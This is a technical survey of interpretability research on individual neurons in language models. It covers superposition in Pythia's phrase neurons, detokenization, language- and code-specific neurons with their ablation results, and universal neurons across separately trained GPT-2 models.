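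Sparse probing on its own only produces candidate neurons, which some later work then tests by changing their values. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses sparse probes to select coordinates, then replaces their values with those from another real text to avoid unnatural values such as zero.

### When one neuron is not enough

Often a probe with one neuron does poorly and a probe with several does well. This may be due to superposition, with several polysemantic neurons jointly representing the feature, or the label may combine features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues discuss two possible examples of such combinations. "Athlete" could be a union of narrower features, with one neuron per sport. "Living female soccer player" could be a composition of three broader features, with separate neurons for living people, women and soccer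 players.

All three arrangements can produce the same jump in performance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each arrangement involves three neurons, and three sports are equally common among the athletes. For the composition, suppose half the people in the dataset are alive, half are women and half play soccer, independently of one another. For superposition, suppose each neuron fires on the labelled feature and, three times as often, on unrelated things that the other two neurons don't fire on.

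| Arrangement | Precision of one neuron | Recall of one neuron | F1 of one neuron | F1 of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union: athletes in three sports | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Composition: living female soccer players | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Superposition: shared with unrelated features | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A linear probe can work for every row. If each neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, the probe adds the three activations and outputs yes when the sum is above 0.5 for the union and above 2.5 for the other two.

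The union is the easiest to recognise, because only one neuron fires on each athlete. In both other cases, all three neurons fire on every positive example, and their precision and recall can be identical. To separate composition from superposition, researchers have to look at the negative examples on which each neuron fires. A neuron that fires on living people of all kinds has a feature of its own, while one that fires on soccer players, tax law and German suffixes is probably polysemantic. Researchers can still disagree about which things are related.

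The largest Pythia model has neurons that track whether a person is alive and whether they are male or female, so composition is a realistic possibility. It is more complicated to study when the neurons are in different layers, because each probe covers only one layer. Gurnee and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Some neurons respond to the names of athletes in particular sports, as the union explanation predicts. But each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary showed that most of these neurons respond to anything about their sport, including players' names. The exception was the neuron for ice hockey players, which seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

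## Compound words in Pythia: concepts shared among several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest example of superposition when they probed for compound words, phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" that mean something different from their parts. Tokenizers often split text in ways that don't match its meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, and "Harvard" becomes "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it. As Kamoda and colleagues recount, Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that early layers put such pieces back together, a process they called detokenization. If so, these layers may have to recognise far more phrases than they have neurons.

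### Probing for 21 phrases

To build the dataset, Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile. They dropped sequences in which one word made the other too easy to guess, then picked 21 by hand that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase, such as "social security", they collected 2,000 short snippets that end with it, 4,000 that end with its first word and a different second word ("social media"), and 4,000 that end with a different first word and its second word ("national security"). The probes read the activations at the last token.

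A neuron that responds to only one of the two words does badly on this test. If it fires on every "security", for example, it finds all 2,000 positive examples but also fires on 4,000 negative ones, which gives a precision of 0.33 and an F1 score of 0.5. But for each phrase, the researchers found many single neurons that separated the positive and negative examples almost perfectly, so these neurons must use information about both words.

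However, every negative example shares a word with the phrase. A neuron that fires on both "social security" and "prime factors" makes no mistakes on the "social security" data, because that data doesn't include "prime factors".

The researchers therefore recorded the neurons' activations on much more text and found that they fire for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. The main example, labelled 70M.L1.N111, is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. It fires on "prime factors", on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"), and on many other sequences in a sample of 300 million tokens.

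Layers are numbered from 0, and layer 1 is the first in which a Pythia neuron can detect a phrase. The attention and MLP layers of each block run in parallel, so the first MLP layer works only with the current token. Neuron 111 doesn't seem to be a rare case. The researchers also show neuron 0 of layer 1 in every Pythia model they studied, and it too responds to unrelated n-grams. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so choosing number 0 is close to choosing at random.

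### Why the top examples mislead

Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training data for the 20 examples that most activate neuron 111. In 16 of them, the neuron fires in the middle of a German word that starts with "Schönhe", as "Schönheit" (beauty) does. Someone who saw only these examples would probably conclude that the neuron detects a German word, and would miss "prime factors" and everything else it responds to.

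Searching more text can make a neuron's top-20 list less representative, because the list ranks examples by activation strength, not by how typical they are. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one rare word and 1 on each of 200 common phrases. If the word appears once in every 50 million tokens, a search of 300 million tokens finds it about six times, leaving 14 places for the phrases. A search of 10 billion tokens finds it about 200 times, so it fills the whole list even though it accounts for very few of the neuron's firings.

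The choice of text also contributed to the BERT "interpretability illusion" mentioned earlier, reported by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from four text collections through BERT and recorded the coordinates of its final layer at the marker that opens each text. Annotators working blind then looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated each coordinate. A coordinate could appear to encode one simple concept, but annotators found an average of about 2.5 different patterns per coordinate across the four collections. The illusion also arose for linear combinations of coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the text, since a typical collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

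These coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was less reason to expect each one to have a single meaning. The figure of 2.5 patterns is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, but the warning about relying on one collection applies to them too.

### How three neurons isolate one phrase

If each neuron fires for many phrases, a later layer can't tell from one neuron which phrase is present. But several neurons together can settle it if their other triggers differ. In a simplified model, three neurons all fire for "social security", and each also fires for its own set of other phrases:

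| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| living room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any competing phrase, so a threshold of 2 separates them, although no single neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that behave much like this. Each activates on "social security" but mostly not when only one of the words is present. Some unrelated inputs activate a single neuron more strongly than the phrase does, but they rarely activate all three. The sum of the three activations almost perfectly separated the phrase from every other token combination the researchers observed. They give further examples for all 21 phrases, from layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter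 model.

This scheme can represent many more phrases than there are neurons. If each phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons belongs to at most one phrase, and each phrase uses three pairs. Nine neurons form 36 pairs, enough for 12 phrases. A layer of the 1B model has 8,192 neurons, which form about 33.5 million pairs, enough for about 11 million phrases. This is an upper limit for idealised neurons that are either on or off, and each neuron would have to respond to about 4,100 phrases.

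A transformer could add the three neurons' activations without any extra components. If their output weights share a direction, the residual stream moves along it in proportion to the sum of the activations, and a later neuron with a suitable bias can apply the threshold. But Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether the output weights share a direction, or what happens when these neurons are ablated, so the model may not detect the phrase this way.

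The chosen neurons may also do well partly by chance, since a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. Testing them on new text would check for this.

### Why phrases can share neurons

The scheme relies on exactly one two-token sequence ending at any given token. If "prime factors", "living room" and "magnetic field" could all end at the same token, the three neurons would again sum to 3, and the model would wrongly register "social security".

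Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model has to detect that the other is absent. A threshold can do this because the absent feature gives only a weak signal. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and the model has to distinguish their combined signal from one feature at double strength, which is much harder with a ReLU or GELU. Phrases of a fixed length never cause simultaneous interference.

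Rare, independent features come close to this ideal. If two such features each occur at 1% of positions, exactly one is present at about 2% of positions, and both are present at only 0.01%. If both features become ten times rarer, interference from their occurring together becomes a hundred times rarer, while the benefit of representing each feature falls only tenfold.

Another advantage of phrases is that they are either present or absent. A graded property might be present at a strength of 0.3, and in the simplified model its three neurons would then sum to 0.9, less than the 1 produced by a rival at full strength. Phrases are also easy to recognise from two clues, the previous token and the current one, whereas working out a text's language may mean adding up many small pieces of evidence, with no sharp line between yes and no.

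However, exactly one phrase ends at each token only if all phrases have the same length. "High school" and "junior high school" end at the same token, so a model that represents both will represent them at the same time, with some interference between them.

### Evidence from the weights

If early layers do rely on superposition, their weights might show it. To predict what to look for, Gurnee and colleagues construct a small network that compresses n features into two dimensions, where exactly one feature is present at a time. They space the features evenly around a circle of radius α and recover them with a ReLU and a bias b. The present feature should come out as 1 and its nearest neighbour as 0, so

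α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0.

Solving these equations gives

| Number of features n | Radius α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.4 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Five features form a pentagon, as in the network that Elhage and colleagues trained. But here only one feature is present at a time, so the bias removes the noise completely. As the number of features grows, neighbouring features get closer together, and separating them takes larger weights and a more negative bias.

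The researchers then multiplied the length of each Pythia neuron's input weight vector by the neuron's bias. Neurons in early layers had unusually large weights together with strongly negative biases, as the construction predicts. Based on this and the other evidence, they suggest that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

The link between these weights and shared neurons is indirect. The construction has one ReLU for each feature, so it describes features compressed in the residual stream, not features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that something other than superposition may explain the weights.

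A dedicated phrase detector could have similar weights. The "Eiffel Tower" neuron described earlier needed a bias of −1.5 to stay inactive when only one of its words was present, and larger input weights would require a proportionally more negative bias. One could check this by measuring the same product for OPT's token detectors. If they also have large weights and negative biases, the pattern isn't specific to superposition.

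### How much of this is superposition

The experiment directly shows that neurons respond to many phrases and that phrases involve several neurons, which can also happen without superposition. The 21 phrases can't establish by themselves that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, since even the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per layer.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that language models must represent more features than they have neurons. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons but has probably learned about more people than that, and most of their names span several tokens. This is plausible, but it isn't a count of the features in any layer.

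Their other reply is an experiment comparing single neurons in the 1B model with random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. The 50 best neurons predicted the phrases better than the 50 best mixtures, so the features are at least partly aligned with individual neurons.

The same experiment raises a difficulty. For most phrases, between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well. This matters because the number of phrases that a layer represents is roughly

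number of neurons × phrases per neuron ÷ neurons per phrase.

If each of 8,192 neurons responds to 100 phrases and each phrase uses three neurons, the layer represents about 273,000 phrases. The layer would represent only 8,192 phrases, with no superposition, if each phrase used 100 neurons. The variety of n-grams that activate neuron 111 makes the first case more likely, but a proper estimate would require measuring how many phrases each neuron responds to and how many neurons each phrase uses, for a random sample of neurons and phrases.

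### How early layers join tokens into words

Recent studies examine detokenization more directly, although mostly with pieces of words instead of phrases. Kamoda and colleagues worked out from GPT-2's weights alone which earlier tokens its first attention layer favours. When the current token is "tarian", one head gives its highest score to "Liber", as in "Libertarian". When it is "iens", another head gives its highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens". The first attention layer therefore already favours the pieces that an MLP layer would need.

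In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested what the MLP layer contributes. They took English words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B, split them artificially, and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the stream for the whole word, near the end of the network. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.91 when "poor" was split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 when "error" was split into "err" and "or".

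They then copied activations from the successful split into the failed one, and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful split's word. Because "po or" and "err or" end with the same piece, any difference between them must reach the last position through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap on average. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo lder" and "fo od", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention apparently brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one.

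Busigin and Pinter found the same division of work in twelve models. Models with rotary position embeddings needed one to five layers to join two pieces, while models with learned position embeddings needed five to ten.

These interventions replaced the output of a whole MLP layer, so they don't show whether the layer combines the pieces with a few dedicated neurons or many shared ones. Busigin and Pinter argue against a key-value lookup because the result changed smoothly as they scaled the MLP output up or down. But they applied the scaling after the nonlinearity. If a single neuron detected "poor", shrinking its output would also weaken the result gradually, so a smooth response is compatible with both possibilities. The experiments also don't show what happens with words that the tokenizer always splits, or with compounds like "social security", whose parts are words in their own right.

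### Dedicated neurons in OPT, shared neurons in Pythia

In OPT's early layers, Voita and colleagues found neurons that each detect one word, while Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia's early layers that respond to a great many unrelated phrases. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | OPT study | Pythia study |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | ReLU | GELU |
| Position information | Learned embeddings | Rotary embeddings |
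| Largest model | 66 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Main target | Single tokens | Two-word phrases |
| Selection of neurons | Few tokens explain almost all firings | Activation separates a chosen phrase from similar ones |
| Text examined | 5 million tokens | 300 million tokens |

The studies' selection methods alone might explain much of the contrast. The OPT criteria exclude any neuron with many unrelated triggers, while the Pythia probes would miss a detector for "security", whose F1 score would be only 0.5. Both model families could therefore contain both kinds of neuron, with each study finding one kind. Even in OPT-66B, token detectors make up less than 1% of the neurons in the lower half.

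The targets also differ greatly in number. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the 2.4 million neurons in the 66B model, but those tokens can form about 2.5 billion pairs. A large model can have a separate neuron for many of its tokens but not for every useful phrase. Only one token occurs at each position, so token detectors could share neurons just as easily as phrase detectors. The lack of simultaneous interference therefore can't explain the difference.

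Model size may matter too, since larger OPT models have more token detectors, but in Pythia the number of neurons needed to identify compound words changed little between the smallest and largest models. The smaller text sample used for OPT could also make its neurons look more specialised than they are. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably be missing from that sample but would appear about 30 times in the Pythia one.

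The role of the nonlinearity is harder to judge. Researchers have designed activation functions to make neurons easier to interpret, so a difference between ReLU and GELU is plausible. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that such designs can remove superposition without making the model worse, and suspect the designs may just hide it.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations without training new models by running both procedures on both families with the same text. If Pythia also has token detectors, and OPT's phrase neurons also respond to unrelated phrases, the contrast would come mainly from what each study looked for. If the families still differed, researchers could then train pairs of models at two or more sizes, with each pair identical except for the use of ReLU or GELU. Examining a random sample of neurons from each model, at all levels of activation, would show how common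 dedicated and shared neurons are.

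## Neurons for languages, code and topics, and the effect of model size

The language of a text, unlike a two-word phrase, applies to every token in a passage and affects almost every prediction. Gurnee and colleagues call such properties context features. They considered these features likely candidates for dedicated neurons and searched Pythia for such neurons.

### Context neurons in Pythia

The probes used activations averaged over passages of up to 512 tokens. They identified neurons for French text, for code in the programming language Go and for US patent documents, among others. Most context neurons were in the middle layers.

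A high average activation doesn't show that a neuron tracks the whole context. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every token of Go code, while another has an activation of 20 on the keyword "func" and zero on everything else. If "func" makes up one token in 20, both neurons average 1, but the second only detects that keyword.

To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on every token and compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1B model (1B.L6.N3108) activates on it only in Go, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. They suggest that such neurons help the model to disambiguate tokens. "Die", for example, is an article in German and a verb in English, and different words tend to follow it in each language.

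### Removing a single neuron

The researchers then set individual context neurons to zero on every token and measured the model's loss, which is its average prediction error. Loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. Setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

Gurnee and colleagues don't say which context the second figure is for. The context neurons they show from the 6.9B model respond to documents from particular sources, such as the patent office, so the two figures may not be for the same feature.

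If the figures are comparable, the effect fell by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons in the model grew by a factor of 43. One neuron's effect therefore shrank roughly in line with its share of the model. Two measurements can't establish a rule, however, and there are at least three possible reasons for the drop:

- **Redundancy:** other neurons carry the same information and make up for the loss.
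- **Finer division of labour:** each neuron handles only part of the job, such as French verb endings.
- **Less importance:** the model gets the information elsewhere, and the neuron merely responds to it.

Removing neurons in groups could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose removing any one of ten neurons raises the loss by 0.2%. If the neurons divide the work, removing all ten should raise the loss by about 2%, and each neuron's removal should affect different tokens. If they compensate for one another, the increase should be well above 2%. If the model gets the information elsewhere, removing even a much larger group should raise the loss only slightly.

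A French neuron's activation is usually near zero outside French text, so fixing it at zero changes little there, whatever the neuron does. The drop in performance on French text is therefore more informative than the lack of one elsewhere, although zeroing a neuron that is usually active may exaggerate its importance.

### Why Gurnee and colleagues don't claim proof

Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. One reason is that the concepts have unclear boundaries. The French neuron also fires on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France when they appear in text in other languages. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, which are part of a program file but are usually in ordinary English. Whether these are exceptions depends on how "French" and "code" are defined, and the model's categories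 may not match dictionary definitions.

Rare triggers are harder to find. If the French neuron also responded to an obscure chemical formula, random samples would probably not include the formula, and French text would fill the list of top examples. Gurnee and colleagues recommend searching for strong activations in text collections that should contain little French. Someone still has to inspect the results, and no finite search can rule out every rare trigger.

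There is also reason to expect hidden triggers, because features that never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model has 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other activations indicate whether the text is code or a novel, so later layers can distinguish the two features. A researcher who tested these neurons only on code would think they were monosemantic.

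### What changes in larger models

To study the effect of size, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on sets of 1 to 256 neurons in each of the seven Pythia models. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to identify programming languages and facts about people. The number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. The smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations of some of the simplest features of a token's appearance. From one model size to the next, some features also gained or lost a single neuron that identified them well, without a clear pattern.

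The researchers explain these results with two hypotheses from earlier work. According to the quantization hypothesis, models first learn the features that reduce the loss most, and larger models learn more of them. Parts of speech reduce the loss enough that even a 70M model learns them, while a dedicated neuron for some fact about people appears only in a larger model.

The other hypothesis is neuron splitting, in which several narrower neurons in a larger model replace one broad neuron. A small model might have one neuron for words in all capitals, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. If half of all capitalised tokens were abbreviations, the abbreviation neuron would have perfect precision as a detector of all-capitals words but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. The best single-neuron score would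 fall as the model grew, even though the model made finer distinctions.

Both processes can happen at once, and they push the probe score in opposite directions. They are hard to test with probe scores alone, because some mixture of the two could produce a rise, a fall or no change. The capitals example is also a suggestion about what larger models might contain. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace a neuron in a smaller model to more specific neurons in a larger one.

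They do propose looking for splitting by predicting the broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. The Pythia models suit this test because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. If splitting occurred, each narrow neuron should match part of the broad neuron's behaviour, and together they should match nearly all of it.

Larger models may also score better partly because of chance matches, which are more likely among 524,288 neurons than among 12,288. Chance matches can't explain why the scores for some features stayed flat or fell.

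### A measure for language neurons

Later studies have looked for language neurons without training probes. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across languages. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron fires. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives q_k, and

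LAPE = −Σ_k q_k log q_k.

The score is zero if the neuron fires in only one language. With seven languages and natural logarithms, it is at most log 7, or about 1.95, when the neuron fires equally often in all of them. Four invented neurons illustrate how it works:

| Neuron | Fires on French | Fires on Spanish | Fires on each of five others | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.75 |
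| B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 1.94 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.75 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.69 |

C has the same score as A although it hardly ever fires, because LAPE depends only on the ratios between languages. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and also require a high firing rate in at least one language (51.5% in the 70B version of LLaMA-2). D scores lower than A, so a neuron that LAPE labels "language-specific" may be specific to two languages. Because the cutoff is a percentage, the method always finds candidates, even in a model without specialised neurons.

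In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates the training data. Alternatively, neurons used for English may also fire on other languages, which would give them high LAPE scores.

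Most of the selected neurons were near the bottom and top of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. In Pythia, by contrast, context neurons were mostly in the middle. This may be because LAPE, unlike Gurnee and colleagues' test with "return", doesn't compare the same token in different contexts. LAPE could therefore select an early neuron that detects Japanese characters or a few common French words, even if it doesn't track the language of the passage. The title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), a study that also uses LAPE, fits this explanation.

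Setting the selected neurons to zero mainly worsened prediction in the target language. The clearest exceptions involved related languages or scripts. Zeroing the French neurons also worsened prediction in Spanish, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their selected neurons. In larger models, more of the neurons were specific to a single language, as expected from neuron splitting.

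The damage was much less specific to one language when LLaMA-2 70B answered questions, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the average rating from 3.70 to 2.74 in Vietnamese, and slightly more in Spanish, from 3.51 to 2.49. Removing random neurons changed no language's average by more than 0.26, so the damage to Spanish is probably not just a result of removing that many neurons.

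### Programming languages

LAPE works less well for code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many programming problems the model could solve in at least one of three attempts. Removing the neurons selected for Go lowered the Go score by 2.6% of its original value and the C++ score by 14.3%, while the JavaScript score rose by 18.2%. Many of these changes may be noise, but the results give little sign that the selected neurons are specific to Go. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also cautions that LAPE's results depend heavily on the chosen thresholds.

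Yin and colleagues devised a different score, the average of

|activation| × |gradient of the loss with respect to the activation|

over code in one language. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activation were zero. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other, and the researchers keep the highest-ranked 1%. Their "neurons" include units in attention layers as well as MLP neurons.

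The table gives the change in each score as a percentage of its original value:

| Model | Neurons removed | Target language | Target language, random neurons | Worst-hit other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C++ (2,290) | −85.9% | −34.6% | Java, −35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Java (1,008) | −44.4% | +3.7% | C++, −9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Python (4,656) | −82.9% | −18.4% | JavaScript, −77.6% |
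| Llama-3.1-8B | Go (315) | −87.7% | −5.3% | C++, −19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ (1,931) | −49.2% | −7.7% | Java, −23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Java (1,809) | −47.6% | −6.4% | Go, −12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Python (9,400) | −42.9% | −28.6% | Java, −20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Go (6,110) | −94.0% | −18.7% | Java, −13.5% |

The effect on other languages is a better test of specificity than damage to the target language, which is expected because the method selects neurons by their estimated effect on the loss. By this test, the Go neurons are specific in both models. The Python neurons in Llama are not, since removing them hurt JavaScript almost as much as Python. In Qwen, removing the Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript, but removing random neurons did two thirds as much damage to Python as removing the Python neurons did. How specific the damage is therefore depends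 on both the language and the model.

### Tests on natural languages from 2026

Several other 2026 studies tested whether neurons for a natural language matter specifically to that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) found that removing the neurons LAPE identifies from LLaMA-2 7B barely changed its scores on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered scores more in most comparisons.

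Le and Li then selected neurons by tracing the model's output back through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution. These neurons had larger effects, and the researchers describe them as "language-selective but non-exclusive", though they seem less selective than that description suggests. Removing the English neurons lowered the English score from 45.8% to 34.8% and the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 28.1%. Guessing would score about 25% on these tests, so English lost about half of its margin over guessing and Vietnamese about three quarters. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, the English score by 2.1 and the Vietnamese score by 3.8.

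The method used to select neurons can also change the conclusion. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They localised language-specific structure by ranking neurons by activation times gradient, but the asymmetry they found between languages reversed under a different ranking method.

The strongest evidence for specific damage comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). Instead of counting how often a neuron fires, its method compares the neuron's full range of activations in each pair of languages. If f and g are the two activation distributions, their overlap is

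∫ min(f(v), g(v)) dv,

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The method selects neurons for which one language, or a small group, overlaps little with all the others.

This can find neurons that LAPE misses because their activations for a language are distinctive but negative. In the models tested, 63% to 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. Removing LAPE's English neurons from Llama-3.1-8B caused no measurable damage, while removing the new method's English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia articles by 1.47 nats. (Both neuron counts and distributions here use only the gate term of each gated neuron.)

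The researchers removed a neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages. Across seven languages, this raised the loss by an average of 1.198 nats in the target language and 0.006 in the others. As with zeroing, some of this contrast comes from the method itself, because the replacement value is more typical of the other languages. But when the researchers shifted random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, the loss in the target language rose by only 0.013 nats, so the large effect depends on which neurons they changed, not just on how far. Removing the neurons also hurt performance on reading comprehension and maths problems in the target language, with little effect on other languages.

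Chinese was an exception in this model. Removing the neurons linked only to Chinese had almost no effect, because 93.3% of the neurons the method linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages. Removing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

These results may also help explain why removing one neuron from Pythia 6.9B had such a tiny effect. The method selected about 425 single-language neurons per language in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing all of a language's neurons raised the loss by an average of 1.2 nats, making the correct next token about 3.3 times less probable on a typical prediction. A single neuron can therefore matter little in a large model even if the model depends heavily on its language neurons as a group. The researchers removed the neurons together, so it is still unclear whether they duplicate one another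 or each contribute something different.

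## Neurons that recur in separately trained GPT-2 models

Most of the neurons described so far come from models trained only once. If Pythia had been trained again from different random starting weights, it might not have developed a French neuron, or that neuron might also have responded to unrelated things. To find out how much depends on the training run, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. They used five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, and repeated some of the work on Pythia.

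### How the study matches neurons

Neuron numbers can't be compared between models, because two neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the layer's output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore matched neurons by their activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile. If v_i is the activation of a neuron in one model and v_j that of a neuron in another, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, their correlation is

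r = average of (v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j).

The correlation between two neurons is 1 if their activations rise and fall in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For each neuron in the first model, the researchers found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, then averaged the four results.

Even if a neuron has no true counterpart, the best of many thousands of candidates will resemble it somewhat, so this average needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those activations, roughly a random rotation, and searched again for the best match. The mixtures carry much the same information, but none corresponds to a single neuron. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best match minus this baseline, so an average of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 give 0.6. The researchers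 count neurons above 0.5 as universal, but acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis.

By this standard, 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't fully explain the difference.

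Some invented cases show what the threshold demands. Suppose that activations are either 0 or 1 and that every feature occurs on 1% of tokens:

| Neuron in the first model | Closest neuron in the second | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on feature A | Fires on A | 1.00 |
| Fires on A | Fires on half the cases of A | 0.71 |
| Fires on A | Fires on a quarter of the cases of A | 0.50 |
| Fires on A and B | Fires on A and C | 0.49 |

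The last two pairs would fail even before subtracting the baseline. A neuron can therefore miss the threshold because the second model divides the feature more finely or combines it with a different one.

A neuron that has a match in one of the four other models usually has a match in all of them. For universal neurons, the gap between the best and worst match across the four models averaged only 0.105. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

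### Which kinds of neuron recur

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example for whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label accounts for. They grouped the neurons into families (layers are numbered from 0):

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Closest match in OPT or Pythia |
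|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | OPT's token detectors |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | None described |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, mostly in layers 4 to 6 | None described |
| Position | Absolute position, in layers 0 to 2 | OPT's positional neurons |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms | Pythia's neurons for kinds of verb |
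| Topic and context | Medical abstracts, places in Canada, non-English text | Pythia's context neurons |

The three main kinds of neuron found in OPT and Pythia also appear in GPT-2, though the match is between types of neuron rather than individual neurons. The match is closest for positional neurons, because both studies used the same test. It is looser for context neurons, since many of those in GPT-2 respond to any non-English text, while Pythia has one that responds specifically to French.

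Two kinds of neuron described earlier are missing from the list, and the method would probably miss both. A dead neuron's activation never varies, so it can't correlate with any other neuron. The method would also miss neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases, like neuron 111 in Pythia, if each training run combined different phrases, as in the last row of the invented cases.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single feature. In other neurons, the input to the nonlinearity typically follows a bell curve. A sum of many small, unrelated influences would produce that shape, although the shape doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

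### Promoting tokens and switching off attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' output weights to look for the roles they play. They found prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, as well as the suppression neurons described earlier, which lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for instance separating tokens that start with a space from those that don't.

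Neurons that promote tokens become more common from about the middle of GPT-2 medium, until neurons that suppress tokens largely replace them at the very end. This pattern is nearly identical in all five training runs and much the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons with the same role can therefore appear at the same depth in separately trained models, even if individual neurons don't match one to one.

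Other neurons control attention heads through the attention sink, the marker at the start of the text. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so when no other token is useful, the head can put all its attention on this marker. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the output from the marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to it nearly switches the head off. A neuron can cause this by writing a vector to the residual stream that makes the head's query match the marker's key.

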